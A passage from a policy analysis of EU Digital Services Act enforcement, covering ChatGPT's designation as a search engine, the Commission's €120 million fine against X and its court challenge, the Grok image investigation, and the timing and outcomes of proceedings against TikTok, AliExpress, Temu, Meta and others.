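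Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network, not its messaging. OpenAI could use this comparison to argue that conversation with ChatGPT falls outside designation. But the Commission excluded WhatsApp's private messages because the DSA expressly leaves them out of its platform definition, and it has mentioned no such exclusion for talking to a chatbot.

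The way ChatGPT works also favours a broad assessment. It searches automatically for some prompts and not for others, so a proper assessment of the search function has to include times when it should have run and didn't. If someone asks for the date of an election and gets an outdated one from the model's training, that is as much a failure of search as of conversation. OpenAI would struggle to assess the two separately. The company could still contest the broad reading in court, and no judge has yet ruled on it.

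Lorente and Gardhouse argue that, because ChatGPT searches automatically, all its users should count towards the 45 million threshold, not only those who receive search results. This made no difference to the designation, because users of search alone far exceeded the threshold. But counting everyone would raise OpenAI's share of the supervisory fee, unless the cap cancelled the increase.

Some of the other duties raise similar problems. OpenAI began showing advertisements to European users of its Free and Go plans in August 2026, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), so it will have to publish a repository of them. It may also have to offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling, but Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU’s move* notes that it first needs to be clarified when a chatbot contains a recommender system. If choosing which sources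 to cite counts as recommending them, OpenAI might need a version of ChatGPT that doesn't use information about the user.

Outside researchers will get a right to request data, which could help them study whether chatbots divert readers from news sites. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries do so. According to TollBit research cited in Verfassungsblog, people click through from chatbots 95.7% less often than from traditional search. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect OpenAI's risk assessment to cover how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources, because the DSA lists media pluralism among the interests at risk.

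### The delay before supervision

| | WhatsApp Channels | ChatGPT search |
|---|---|---|
| First reported average above 45 million | 46.8 million | 120.4 million |
| End of that six-month period | 31 December 2024 | 30 September 2025 |
| Designation | 26 January 2026 | 31 August 2026 |
| Wait until designation | Almost 13 months | 11 months |
| Extra duties apply | Mid-May 2026 | January 2027 |
| Total wait | About 16½ months | About 15 months |

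The two waits were similar in length but seem to have had different causes. Channels was easy to classify, and the Commission spent time checking its user count. ChatGPT's user count was nearly three times the threshold, but the Commission had difficulty deciding what kind of service it was. After eleven months it had chosen a category but had not publicly settled how far the designation extends. Unless the unpublished decision answers that question more fully, the Commission could perhaps have chosen the category much earlier and left the scope to supervision.

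ChatGPT's real delay was also longer than the table suggests, because its audience grew so much between two reports. The six-month average rose from 41.3 million at the end of March 2025 to 120.4 million at the end of September. If it grew at a steady rate, that was about 20% a month:

(120.4 / 41.3)^(1/6) ≈ 1.195

At that rate, ChatGPT's average passed 45 million around mid-April 2025, two weeks after the end of a period in which it was just below the threshold. The public found out six months later. January 2027 is more than twenty months after the average passed the threshold.

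Averaging also understates the size of a growing service. If a service grows by 20% a month, it has about 68 million users by the time its six-month average reaches 45 million. The average filters out brief spikes, but it makes the rule slow to react to sustained growth.

The Commission had a warning in spring 2025, when OpenAI's figure was nearly four times the previous one and only 8% below the threshold. If the Commission had asked for an updated count at the end of June, it would have received an average of about 70 million, on the same assumption of steady growth. Officials could also have started on the legal classification then, when it was fairly obvious they would need it.

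A year's delay matters more for ChatGPT search than for a service like Channels, whose audience grew by about 10% between its two reported figures. ChatGPT search gained another 65 million users between its first report above the threshold and its latest one, and it started carrying advertisements in the meantime. The Act's general rules for search engines already applied to OpenAI, but it had no duty under the Act to assess systemic risks or submit to an outside audit. The public may not see OpenAI's first risk assessment until 2028, because the audit comes before publication.

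Once the duties apply, they could delay new models in ChatGPT, because a more capable model might well need a risk assessment before launch. MLex raised the possibility that this would happen, at least in Europe, while OpenAI's competitors faced no such rules. Compliance is also expensive. For a single large platform, Verfassungsblog cites estimates of $150 million from the CCIA Research Center and €260 million a year from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. The possible delays and the compliance costs are reasons to apply the same rules promptly to competing chatbots once they are large enough.

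ChatGPT was the only standalone chatbot on the European Commission's list in November 2026. Grok, the chatbot built into X, has been under investigation since January as part of that platform and has no separate user count. Other chatbots could be close to the threshold without the public knowing, because only platforms and search engines have to publish their user numbers. A company has no reason to report if it considers its chatbot to be neither. ChatGPT's designation makes that position much harder to defend for a chatbot that searches the web.

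## X: the first fine under the Act

Designation gives the Commission the power to fine a service, but the Commission did not issue its first fine until more than two and a half years after the first designations. On 5 December 2025 it fined the provider of the social network X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for three breaches: a misleading "verified" badge, a poor public record of advertisements, and obstacles for researchers who wanted public data. This was its first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act, a final finding that a provider has broken the law. Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in October 2022, is personally liable for the fine along with three of his companies.

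### Two years from opening to decision

X submitted its first risk assessment report on 14 September 2023, after the 28 August deadline, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025). The Commission opened formal proceedings on 18 December 2023. Officials interviewed people, tested X's tools and sent the company five requests for information. On 12 July 2024 they issued preliminary findings, the provisional charges to which a provider can reply. X replied on 26 September, after two extensions of the deadline. Musk, whom the Commission had also addressed, did not reply.

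Another fourteen months passed before the European Commission fined X. EDRi's *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X*, a statement by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the decision but said it "comes very late". The steps the Commission lists for those months are mostly letters, audit reports and questions about X's changing corporate structure. In February 2025 X asked for prompt feedback, and officials answered that they were still investigating.

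There are innocent explanations for the delay. The decision is about 180 pages long, the Commission knew that X would probably sue, and after a corporate reorganisation in 2025 it had to work out again who the provider was. But the three charges were the same in December 2025 as in July 2024, so most of the investigation was probably over well before the fine. No public evidence shows whether politics delayed the decision.

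### The blue checkmark

Article 25 bans online platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users. It also applies to platforms below the 45 million threshold.

Twitter introduced its blue badge in 2009 for well-known people at risk of impersonation, and staff checked that each account belonged to the person named. Less than two weeks after Musk took over, the company began selling the badge for $7.99 a month. Accounts impersonating Donald Trump, the drug company Eli Lilly and others caused enough trouble that it paused sales after two days. When sales resumed in December 2022, a buyer needed an account at least 90 days old and a verified phone number. X later added identity checks, but they are voluntary.

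The European Commission objected that X had kept the look of the old badge while removing the checks behind it. Users who clicked on the badge still saw "This account is verified". According to the Commission, this meant only that the account had a verifiable phone number and a credit card, and that X hadn't detected it impersonating anyone. X said that people reviewed every application. The Commission used X's figures for reviewers and applications to calculate that a review lasted no more than 53 to 79 seconds on average.

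X argued that users generally knew what the badge now meant and that Twitter's old system had faults of its own. The first argument has some force for people who followed the change in the news, but much less for someone who joined later or who sees an invented account with an ordinary name. A foreign government posing as a local voter is harder to spot than an account named Donald Duck. X also ranks paying subscribers' replies higher, so more people see them.

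The fine for the badge was €45 million.

### The advertising repository

Article 39 requires a designated service to make its advertising repository searchable by several criteria at once, so that a researcher could, for example, find every advertisement that one company aimed at users in Poland. The repository must also be accessible through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software retrieve the records.

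The Commission found that X's advertisement repository tool was neither searchable nor reliable, and that the records weren't available through an API. It ordered X to shorten the response time, display results on X's own site instead of relying on third-party software, and let people search by all the information that the Act requires for each advertisement. Amazon had gone to court to keep its repository private. X had published its repository, but making it so hard to search may have protected advertisers' secrets almost as well as keeping it private.

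X disputed all of this and pointed to its independent audit. The European Commission replied that it doesn't have to accept an audit's findings without question, particularly when the audit reaches no conclusion on duties already under investigation. That is reasonable, but it shows a weakness in the annual audits. If auditors leave out whatever the Commission is investigating, their audits are least useful for judging the duties where compliance is most in doubt.

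This breach accounted for €35 million.

### Researchers' access to public data

Under Article 40(12), researchers who study systemic risks can get data that is already public on a designated service, without undue delay and in real time where technically possible. This right is separate from vetted researchers' access to internal data. It matters because researchers can't read millions of posts one at a time, so they need either an API or permission to scrape, which means copying pages automatically.

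Twitter gave academics access through an API until it closed the programme in the spring of 2023. For the first ten weeks of the new duty, X had no defined application procedure, although it later argued that researchers could have written to a general email address. It introduced a procedure in November 2023. The Commission found that X then rejected applicants because of their location or institution, on grounds that went beyond the Act. X also handled applications slowly, gave successful applicants too little data, and prohibited scraping in its terms of service.

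Like Zalando and Stripchat, X complained that the Commission had given no guidance. The complaint is fairest about the amount of data, since Article 40 doesn't specify how many posts a researcher should get. It is a weak excuse for closing an existing programme without an adequate replacement. The Commission noted that the company had nearly two decades of experience supplying public data to researchers.

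The fine for this breach was €40 million.

### How the Commission set the fine

A fine under the Act depends on the nature, gravity, duration and recurrence of the breach. The Commission had no guidelines for setting these fines, so it borrowed its approach from competition law.

| Breach | Nature, in the Commission's view | Fine, in € million | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue checkmark | Particularly serious | 45 | 37.5% |
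| Advertising repository | At least serious | 35 | 29.2% |
| Researchers' access | At least serious | 40 | 33.3% |

The Commission rated the checkmark the worst of the three breaches because it harms users directly, while the other two harm them indirectly by obstructing research and supervision. It based its assessment of gravity partly on X's audience, which was 94.8 million people in the EU by April 2025. X objected that the same reasoning would count against any large platform. That is true, so the user count that brings a service under supervision can also raise its fines.

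All three breaches had lasted at least 27 months, which the Commission called a medium duration. X had no earlier infringements under the Act. There were no aggravating circumstances, and the novelty of the law counted in X's favour.

After these assessments, the European Commission states the three amounts. It doesn't give a starting figure, a percentage for each factor or a discount for novelty, so an outsider can't work out why the fine for the checkmark was €45 million and not €20 million or €90 million. The Commission argues that EU courts require it only to show clearly which factors it took into account. A fixed formula would also let companies calculate in advance what a breach would cost them. But without any arithmetic, it is hard to tell whether the next company gets equal treatment.

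The legal maximum is 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover for each breach, and the Commission defined the provider as the whole economic unit that Musk controls. X supplied a figure only for X Holdings, the parent company of the social network, and the published text blacks it out. However, the Commission says that even the combined €120 million is within 6% of X Holdings' turnover, which must therefore have been at least:

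€120 million / 0.06 = €2 billion

The maximum fine was then at least €120 million for one breach and at least €360 million for all three. X's fine was at most a third of what the law allowed under the narrowest definition of the provider, and a smaller share under the Commission's own definition. If Musk's companies had a combined turnover of €10 billion, for instance, the three maximums would total €1.8 billion, and the fine would be under 7% of that.

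Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026) reported that Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee called the fine "nearly 6%" of X's global revenue. That figure may be roughly right for X Holdings alone, but it gives the false impression that the Commission imposed almost the maximum fine.

It is unclear whether €120 million is enough to deter X. The fine is about €1.27 for each EU user, and around 1.5 million subscribers paying $7.99 a month would bring in the same sum in a year. The Commission says it must duly consider the profit from a breach when it sets a fine, but it gives no figure for X's profit in its reasoning on the amount.

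### The court challenge

Three actions reached the General Court on 16 February 2026. Brandstätter and Crofts (2026) reported in *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court* that Musk brought one, X.AI Holdings another, and X's Irish company and X Holdings the third. A company that challenges its fine must still pay it provisionally or provide a financial guarantee by the due date.

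X.AI Holdings disputes that it can be fined for X's conduct. The Commission addressed the 2023 designation to X's Irish company alone, but it imposed the fine jointly on four parties and can collect the full amount from any of them. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) lists eight pleas. X.AI Holdings argues that nobody notified it of a designation, that the competition-law concept of a "single economic entity" does not apply under the Act, and that the Commission fined it for a period before it was incorporated.

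Some of these points look fairly strong. The preliminary findings went to the Irish company, to X Holdings and to Musk, so X.AI Holdings never received charges. If X.AI Holdings wins only on that ground, the other three would presumably still owe the fine. A ruling that rejected the idea of a single economic entity would weaken enforcement much more, because the ceiling on fines could shrink to the turnover of the platform's own company, and any group could limit its exposure by putting its platform in a small subsidiary.

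The companies also complain about access to the evidence, according to *X challenges EU's evidence handling in Digital Services Act court appeal* (Brandstätter and Hirst, 2026). The Commission let X's outside advisers read the full file in a room on its premises for five working days. The advisers asked for copies they could share with X, and the Commission refused most of these requests but released 33 documents. The advisers used all five days and didn't ask for more, which weakens any complaint about time but doesn't answer the complaint that X itself couldn't see much of the evidence. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) points out that the Commission applies a general presumption against disclosing what it collects.

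On the substance, X.AI Holdings argues that the Commission read all three duties too broadly and applied the ban on deceptive design contrary to the Act's aim of promoting free speech.

### What X has changed since

The Commission gave X 60 working days to explain how it would end the deception over the badge, and 90 to end it. X submitted its proposals on time, according to media reports cited in Leibniz-HBI's *EU Proceedings Against X*, but the proposals don't seem to have satisfied consumer groups. In *Renting credibility* (July 2026), written for the consumer organisation BEUC, Samyn and Rossetti say that scammers can exploit confusion over the badge, and that the real danger is how X's algorithm treats accounts that have it.

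For the other two breaches, X had to submit an action plan. The Commission accepted it on 16 July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will improve the search tool, open the repository through an API, screen researchers' applications faster, give them free data, and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping. An outside audit will follow. If X keeps to the timetable, it will comply with these duties in January 2027, more than three years after they took effect.

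The Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points that X must take into account, although the European Board for Digital Services had advised a month earlier that the plan was insufficient, mainly because of its audit provisions. Tech Policy Press' *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* argues that the plan solves only half the problem, because it doesn't settle what data researchers will find once X gives them access.

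### Illegal content, recommendations and Grok

The three breaches in the fine were the easier part of the case, because officials could establish much of it by clicking on a badge, running searches and reading X's terms. The proceedings, opened in December 2023, also covered how X handles illegal content and how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. Deciding those issues requires a judgment about what a reasonable platform would have done. Those broader investigations continued after the fine, according to PPC Land's *European Commission fines X €120 million for transparency violations*.

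On 26 January 2026 the Commission extended its existing proceedings against X to cover more of X's duties on its recommender systems, which choose the posts that people see. It also opened a new investigation into X's chatbot Grok that day (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get Grok to undress people in photographs by typing a short request. Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to estimates cited in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

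The Commission is examining whether X carried out the required risk assessment before adding Grok's features to the platform, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. Early evidence is unfavourable to X, as Vergnolle found that none of its three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission already had some awareness of the risks of AI-generated content, since it had sent X questions about them in March 2024.

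X could argue that Grok is a separate product that its risk reports don't have to cover. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between the two and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a "related system", which the reports must include. This seems clearly right for the version inside X, where people made and shared the pictures. A decision would also help settle how much of ChatGPT OpenAI has to assess, because that also depends on what counts as a "related system".

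The Commission hadn't decided the Grok case when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026. She argues that if the Commission can't secure meaningful consequences over child abuse images, where illegality is clearest, it has little hope of doing so over disinformation or addictive design.

### Pressure from Washington

President Trump had threatened in August 2025 to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. After the December fine, Secretary of State Marco Rubio was among the officials who accused Europe of targeting those companies, according to Tech Digest's *EU fines X €120 million for violating Digital Services Act*. Later that month, the State Department imposed US entry bans on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the Act's first enforcement, and on four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. The Commission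 condemned the bans.

In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in the General Court. The Commission's Thomas Regnier replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens and was ready to defend its case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

House Republicans obtained the decision by subpoena and posted it on 28 January 2026, calling the Commission's reasoning "weak and a pretext for censorship". Jackson and Szóka (2026) dispute that reading in *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 million X Decision*, and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen has also rejected the charge of censorship.

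The text mostly supports her. It doesn't order X to remove any posts or accounts, and two of its three parts would give the public more information. The demand that X stop "misleading algorithmic amplification" of accounts with the badge comes closest to regulating speech, because it would affect whose replies people see. But the Commission objects to X selling prominence under a label that suggests it has vetted the account, regardless of the owner's opinions. The censorship argument could be stronger in the unfinished investigation into illegal content if the Commission ends up telling X how to moderate lawful posts.

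Keeping the decision secret made the accusation easier to believe. The Republicans published it before the EU did (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *EU Decision Behind €120m Fine on Musk’s X Released by US Lawmakers*). The Commission released its own version only months later, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*.

Nearly half of the companies with designated services are not American, according to EU Law Analysis (2025). This is good evidence that the Act doesn't single out American companies for designation, but it doesn't show whether the Commission enforces the rules evenly. American pressure hasn't stopped enforcement. On 3 December 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

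### Should a political body be the regulator?

The Act requires each national Digital Services Coordinator to be completely independent, and the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. But the Commission is led by politicians, and it also proposes EU laws and negotiates trade agreements. It may have to decide on a fine for an American company while seeking a tariff deal with the United States.

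X alleged "prosecutorial bias" in a statement quoted by Bitdefender, and the Commission did investigate the case, bring the charges and set the penalty. Digital rights groups fear the opposite, that the Commission is too lenient with companies that have powerful friends. The Commission's secrecy makes both suspicions hard to test. Outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether lawyers or trade negotiators caused the fourteen-month delay between X's reply and the fine.

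The obvious alternative is an independent EU agency that enforces the Act and has no part in trade policy. The Board, made up of national regulators who must be independent, judged X's action plan insufficient, but the Commission accepted it. An agency run by people like the Board's members might well have required X to revise the plan. This is only one case, and the Commission may have been right to prefer an imperfect plan now to a better one after more argument.

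There is a decent case for leaving enforcement with the Commission. Setting up an agency would require new legislation, which would reopen the Act while the US government is attacking it, and the team that the Commission has spent years hiring would have to move or start again. EU case law also limits how much discretion lawmakers can give an agency, and deciding whether a platform has reduced its risks "reasonably" takes a lot of discretion. Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, whereas the head of an agency would answer to voters even less directly. An agency wouldn't escape American pressure either, because the State Department could bar its director from the United States as easily as it barred a former commissioner.

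The Commission could fix some of the problem without a new body. It could publish its decisions within weeks, explain in detail why it departs from the Board's advice, and set itself a deadline for deciding once a company has replied to the charges. These steps would not remove the conflict between trade and enforcement, but the Commission would at least have to explain publicly a delay like the one in X's case.

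## The Commission's enforcement record as a whole

X's two-year wait for a decision was about normal. By 5 December 2026 the Commission had opened 16 formal proceedings under the Act, involving 13 services. It had imposed three fines, totalling €870 million, and accepted four sets of commitments. Commitments are promises that the Commission makes legally binding, and in return it drops the matters they cover without finding a breach.

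The table combines the Commission's enforcement log, last updated on 6 November 2026, with its announcements since then. Each of Meta's two cases covers both Facebook and Instagram. A number in brackets is the age of a pending case.

| Service | Subject | Opened | Preliminary findings | Outcome so far | Months to first findings | Months to first final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Illegal content, deceptive design, advertising, researchers' data | 18 Dec 2023 | Jul 2024 | €120 million fine, Dec 2025; rest open | 7 | 24 |
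| TikTok | Minors, addictive design, advertising, researchers' data | 19 Feb 2024 | May and Oct 2025; Feb, Jul and Nov 2026 | Commitments on advertising, Dec 2025; rest open | 15 | 22 |
| AliExpress | Illegal products, advertising, tracing of traders | 14 Mar 2024 | Jun 2025 | Commitments, Jun 2025; €550 million fine, Jul 2026 | 15 | 15 |
| TikTok Lite | Reward scheme | 22 Apr 2024 | None | Commitments, Aug 2024 | – | 3 |
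| Facebook, Instagram | Scam advertisements, reporting of illegal content, researchers' data | 30 Apr 2024 | Oct 2025, Dec 2026 | Commitments on reporting and complaints, Nov 2026; rest open | 18 | 31 |
| Facebook, Instagram | Minors, addictive design | 16 May 2024 | Apr and Jul 2026 | Open | 23 | (31) |
| Temu | Illegal products | 31 Oct 2024 | Jul 2025, Nov 2026 | €200 million fine, May 2026; rest open | 9 | 19 |
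| TikTok | Elections | 17 Dec 2024 | None | Open | (24) | (24) |
| Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX (three cases) | Protection of minors | 27 May 2025 | Mar 2026 | Open | 10 | (18) |
| XVideos | Protection of minors | 27 May 2025 | None listed | Open | (18) | (18) |
| Grok on X | Sexualised images, risk assessment | 26 Jan 2026 | None | Open | (10) | (10) |
| Shein | Illegal products, addictive design, recommendations | 17 Feb 2026 | None | Open | (10) | (10) |
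| Snapchat | Child safety (presumed) | 26 Mar 2026 | None | Open | (8) | (8) |
| Booking.com | Fraudulent listings, phishing | 21 Oct 2026 | None | Open | (1) | (1) |

### How many services, and how long it takes

The Commission has designated 29 services at one time or another, counting Stripchat, and has investigated 45% of them. The share is exactly half if we exclude ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, which have no extra duties until January 2027.

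Nine of the 16 proceedings have reached preliminary findings, after a median of ten months. That figure is too low for two reasons. First, three of the nine are the pornography cases, which the Commission opened on one day and brought to preliminary findings together on another. Counting them as one case raises the median to 15 months. Second, the median leaves out cases still waiting for preliminary findings, which are more likely to be the slow ones. TikTok's election case, which followed Romania's 2024 presidential election, has already been open longer than any of the nine took to reach preliminary findings.

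Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they estimate survival times while some patients are still alive. Their usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, works here too. Take each age at which a case received findings, and work out what share of the cases still waiting at that age did *not* receive them. Multiplying these shares gives the proportion of cases that wait longer:

13/14 × 11/12 × 7/10 × 5/6 ≈ 0.497

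The first fraction is for the seven-month mark, when 14 cases were still waiting and X's case received its findings. The other fractions are for Temu at nine months, the three pornography sites at ten, and TikTok at 15. Multiplying the fractions up to and including TikTok's gives just under a half, so the corrected median is 15 months. Counting the three pornography cases as one also gives 15 months.

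The time to a first final decision, meaning a fine or a set of commitments, needs a similar correction. The median was about 20 months for the six proceedings that have produced one, and rises to almost 24 after allowing for the open cases. These figures are rough because, with so few cases, one or two quick decisions could change them noticeably.

The times to first findings also make the Commission look faster than it is, because first findings often cover only part of a case. TikTok received its fifth set of findings almost 33 months after its case opened. Only the TikTok Lite and AliExpress cases seem to have closed completely, after three and 28 months respectively, and a median of two numbers so far apart isn't informative.

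The DSA sets no deadline for an investigation, but it does set deadlines for the steps that follow a fine. The provider has to submit an action plan, the European Board for Digital Services then has a month to comment on it, and the Commission has another month to decide. Temu's plan was due on 28 August 2026, and the Commission accepted it on 26 October, two days before the time limit. The Commission seems able to work quickly when it has a legal deadline, though this is only one case.

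### TikTok Lite: withdrawn in 105 days

In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a lighter version of its app, in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange them for rewards such as shopping vouchers. The Commission suspected that this rewards scheme would be addictive, particularly for children. TikTok had a duty to assess the risks of such a feature before launching it.

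The Commission asked TikTok for information on 17 April. Five days later it opened proceedings and said it intended to impose interim measures, which are urgent orders that apply during an investigation. TikTok suspended the scheme on 24 April. It promised to withdraw the scheme from the EU and not to bring it back in another form, and the Commission made that promise binding on 5 August.

No other case has gone nearly as fast, probably in part because the Commission threatened an immediate order. The Commission's log lists no other formal threat of this kind, even over Grok. But the scheme was also new and available in only two countries, so TikTok gave up very little by dropping it. The company has not been as quick to change its main app, which the Commission has been investigating for addictive design since February 2024.

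### AliExpress: promises and a fine

On 18 June 2025 the Commission split its case against AliExpress, a marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, accepting commitments on some points and issuing preliminary findings on the rest. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) lists recommender systems, advertising transparency and the tracing of traders among the matters the commitments resolved.

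Commitments let the Commission avoid proving a breach, and they make later enforcement easier. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act* explains that breaking a commitment is automatically a breach of the Act, so officials would need to show only that AliExpress had broken one. But the value of commitments depends on their wording. According to Jahangir, the Commission later found that AliExpress's commitments lacked specific, measurable targets and external verification. This criticism is awkward because the Commission had itself accepted them, and a little puzzling because the case log mentions a monitoring trustee.

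The preliminary findings led to a €550 million fine for AliExpress on 20 July 2026, the largest under the Act so far. *DSA tracker #10* (datalawgy) quotes the Commission's complaints that the company's risk assessment lacked quantitative metrics and didn't properly evaluate whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products. The company's safeguards were also inadequate. For example, sellers could get around product checks by listing an item in the wrong category. *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) adds that counterfeits, unsafe toys and dangerous cosmetics stayed on sale for several weeks after being identified.

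That last finding is the most damaging, because leaving a toy on sale after being told it is unsafe is much harder to defend than failing to catch every bad listing in advance. No marketplace with millions of listings can catch them all, and AliExpress could reasonably argue about how many missed listings are too many.

AliExpress said the fine was disproportionate and did not account for significant improvements. Fortune (2026) reports that the fine covers conduct until at least June 2025, so later improvements wouldn't undo the breach, although they should matter for the action plan. *AliExpress hit with record EU fine* (Oelofse, 2026) reports that the company also plans to appeal. Its action plan was due on 20 October, so the Commission's decision on the plan would be due by about 20 December.

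### Temu: the chargers that caught fire

The Commission opened its case against Temu five months after designating it, and about a month after the extra duties began. BEUC's *Commission's findings on Temu is a first step* notes that the organisation had already complained to the Commission in 2024, and that 17 other consumer groups had taken the same complaint to their national authorities.

An independent testing organisation then bought products on Temu for the Commission in a mystery shopping exercise. A "very high percentage" of the chargers failed basic safety tests, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Many of the baby toys contained chemicals above the legal limits or had parts that could come off and choke a child. Cyprus Mail's *EU fines Temu €200 million over unsafe products* (2026) quotes a senior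 official as saying that some chargers "overheated and caught fire". Customs and market surveillance authorities also found high failure rates in the categories they tested.

The testers chose kinds of product that are often dangerous, so their results can't be applied to everything on Temu. The Commission's conclusion that shoppers are "very likely to encounter illegal items" is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose that only 1% of listings were illegal and that someone looked at 100 of them at random. The chance of seeing at least one illegal listing would be:

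1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Any very large marketplace would probably fail that test, including a fairly careful one.

The Commission fined Temu on 28 May 2026 for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products, and the test purchases are good evidence of that failure. Temu based its 2024 assessment on general information about online shopping, although it could have cheaply bought and tested a sample of chargers from its own site. It also didn't properly examine how its recommendations and influencer promotions might spread illegal products.

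Temu replied that the decision concerned its first assessment and did not reflect its current systems (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine*). A fine of €200 million is harsh for a first attempt. However, the Commission also relied on an interim report from 2025, and a company should know from the start that its risk assessment has to examine its own platform.

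On 17 November 2026, three weeks after accepting the action plan, the Commission issued a second set of preliminary findings, which concern Temu's safeguards (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). Temu asks sellers for test reports on only a very small share of products and often doesn't check the reports it receives, according to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026). Temu has classed toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but doesn't prioritise them in physical checks.

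AliExpress received one fine covering both its risk assessment and its safeguards, whereas Temu may receive a separate fine for each. Splitting the Temu case let the Commission finish the simpler part, on the risk assessment, in 19 months, compared with 28 months for the AliExpress case. But the decision on Temu's safeguards, which will determine whether dangerous chargers stay on sale, comes second.

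### Supervision without a formal case

Most of the Commission's contact with designated services happens outside formal proceedings. The usual first step is a request for information, in which officials put written questions to a provider. Counting each service separately, the log lists 76 published requests:

| Year | Published requests | Formal proceedings opened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15 | 1 |
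| 2024 | 50 | 7 |
| 2025 | 11 | 4 |
| 2026 (requests to 6 November) | 0 | 4 |

The Commission sent a third of its 2024 requests on 18 January, when it wrote to 17 of the first 19 services. It left out only Wikipedia and X, which was already under investigation. The log probably misses some requests, because the Commission's decision against X mentions five and the log has four. Still, the drop since 2024 is too large for missing entries to explain. The Commission seems to have moved from requesting information to pursuing cases, or at least to making its requests less publicly.

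Of the 23 services that received a published request for information, 12 later faced a formal case. In September 2025 the Commission asked Booking.com, Apple's App Store, Bing, Google Play and Google Search how they deal with financial scams (European Commission, *Commission requests information under Digital Services Act*, 2025). Thirteen months later it opened proceedings against Booking.com alone. Outsiders can't tell whether the other four gave good answers or the Commission hasn't got to them yet.

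Sometimes a request for information is enough to make a platform change its practices. In March 2024 the Commission questioned LinkedIn after civil society groups complained that advertisers could use people's membership of LinkedIn groups to target them on sensitive matters. Twelve weeks later LinkedIn switched the option off in the EU. The Commission never opened a case, so it didn't have to decide whether the option was illegal. This suited both sides but left other companies without a ruling to learn from.

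### How good are the risk assessments and audits?

The yearly risk assessments and outside audits are supposed to provide much of the supervision of a service, whether or not the Commission is investigating it. If the assessments are poor, officials have to find the risks themselves, as they did with Temu.

The broadest evidence comes from the European Board for Digital Services, which published its second yearly report on systemic risks in July 2026. According to Jahangir, it found that outsiders consistently identified risks that the platforms' own assessments had missed. In a paper summarised by datalawgy, the bff, a German federation of women's counselling centres, argues that reports by Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, Pornhub and XVideos systematically trivialise gender-based violence.

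Vergnolle found no mention of Grok in X's reports, and found that the reports treat the protection of minors mostly as keeping children off the platform. An assessment with that focus can easily miss the risk to a child who has never used X but whose photograph someone else uploads and alters. In one report, X rated the spread of child abuse material a low risk but also called it a "highly adversarial area".

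The Commission's provisional case against Meta over scam advertisements is different because Meta did identify the risk, in each of its first four annual reports on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission says the risk stayed largely unchanged throughout, which Meta can still contest. If the Commission is right, Meta reported the same problem every year without fixing it, and better reports wouldn't have helped much.

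All this evidence is skewed towards bad assessments. The Commission describes an assessment in detail mainly when it is accusing the company that wrote it, and campaigners tend to study subjects where they expect failures. It is fair to conclude that serious omissions are common, but nobody has shown how common. Providers also lack an official example to follow. The DSA asks the Board to identify best practices for reducing risks, but datalawgy notes that both of the Board's reports so far describe what companies do without calling any of it "best".

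X's auditor reached no conclusion on the duties that the Commission was investigating, which is an obvious gap in the audits. The marketplace and scam cases suggest that audits may not be of much use to the Commission either. When it announced the Temu fine, the Commission listed its main evidence: risk reports, answers to its questions, information from third parties, test purchases and official safety data. For Meta's scam advertisements, it listed public evidence, internal responses, Meta's answers and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian authorities. Neither list includes an audit. The lists aren't necessarily complete, and Temu's first audit may have come too late to help. But Meta had been through several annual audits by then, and the Commission would probably have cited one that had uncovered the problem.

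### Which services the Commission chooses

The Commission designates services by size, using a threshold of 45 million users, but size doesn't explain which of them it investigates. It has never opened proceedings under the Act against the four largest services, which are YouTube, Google Search, Google Play and Google Maps. Amazon's store hasn't faced a case either, although three other marketplaces have.

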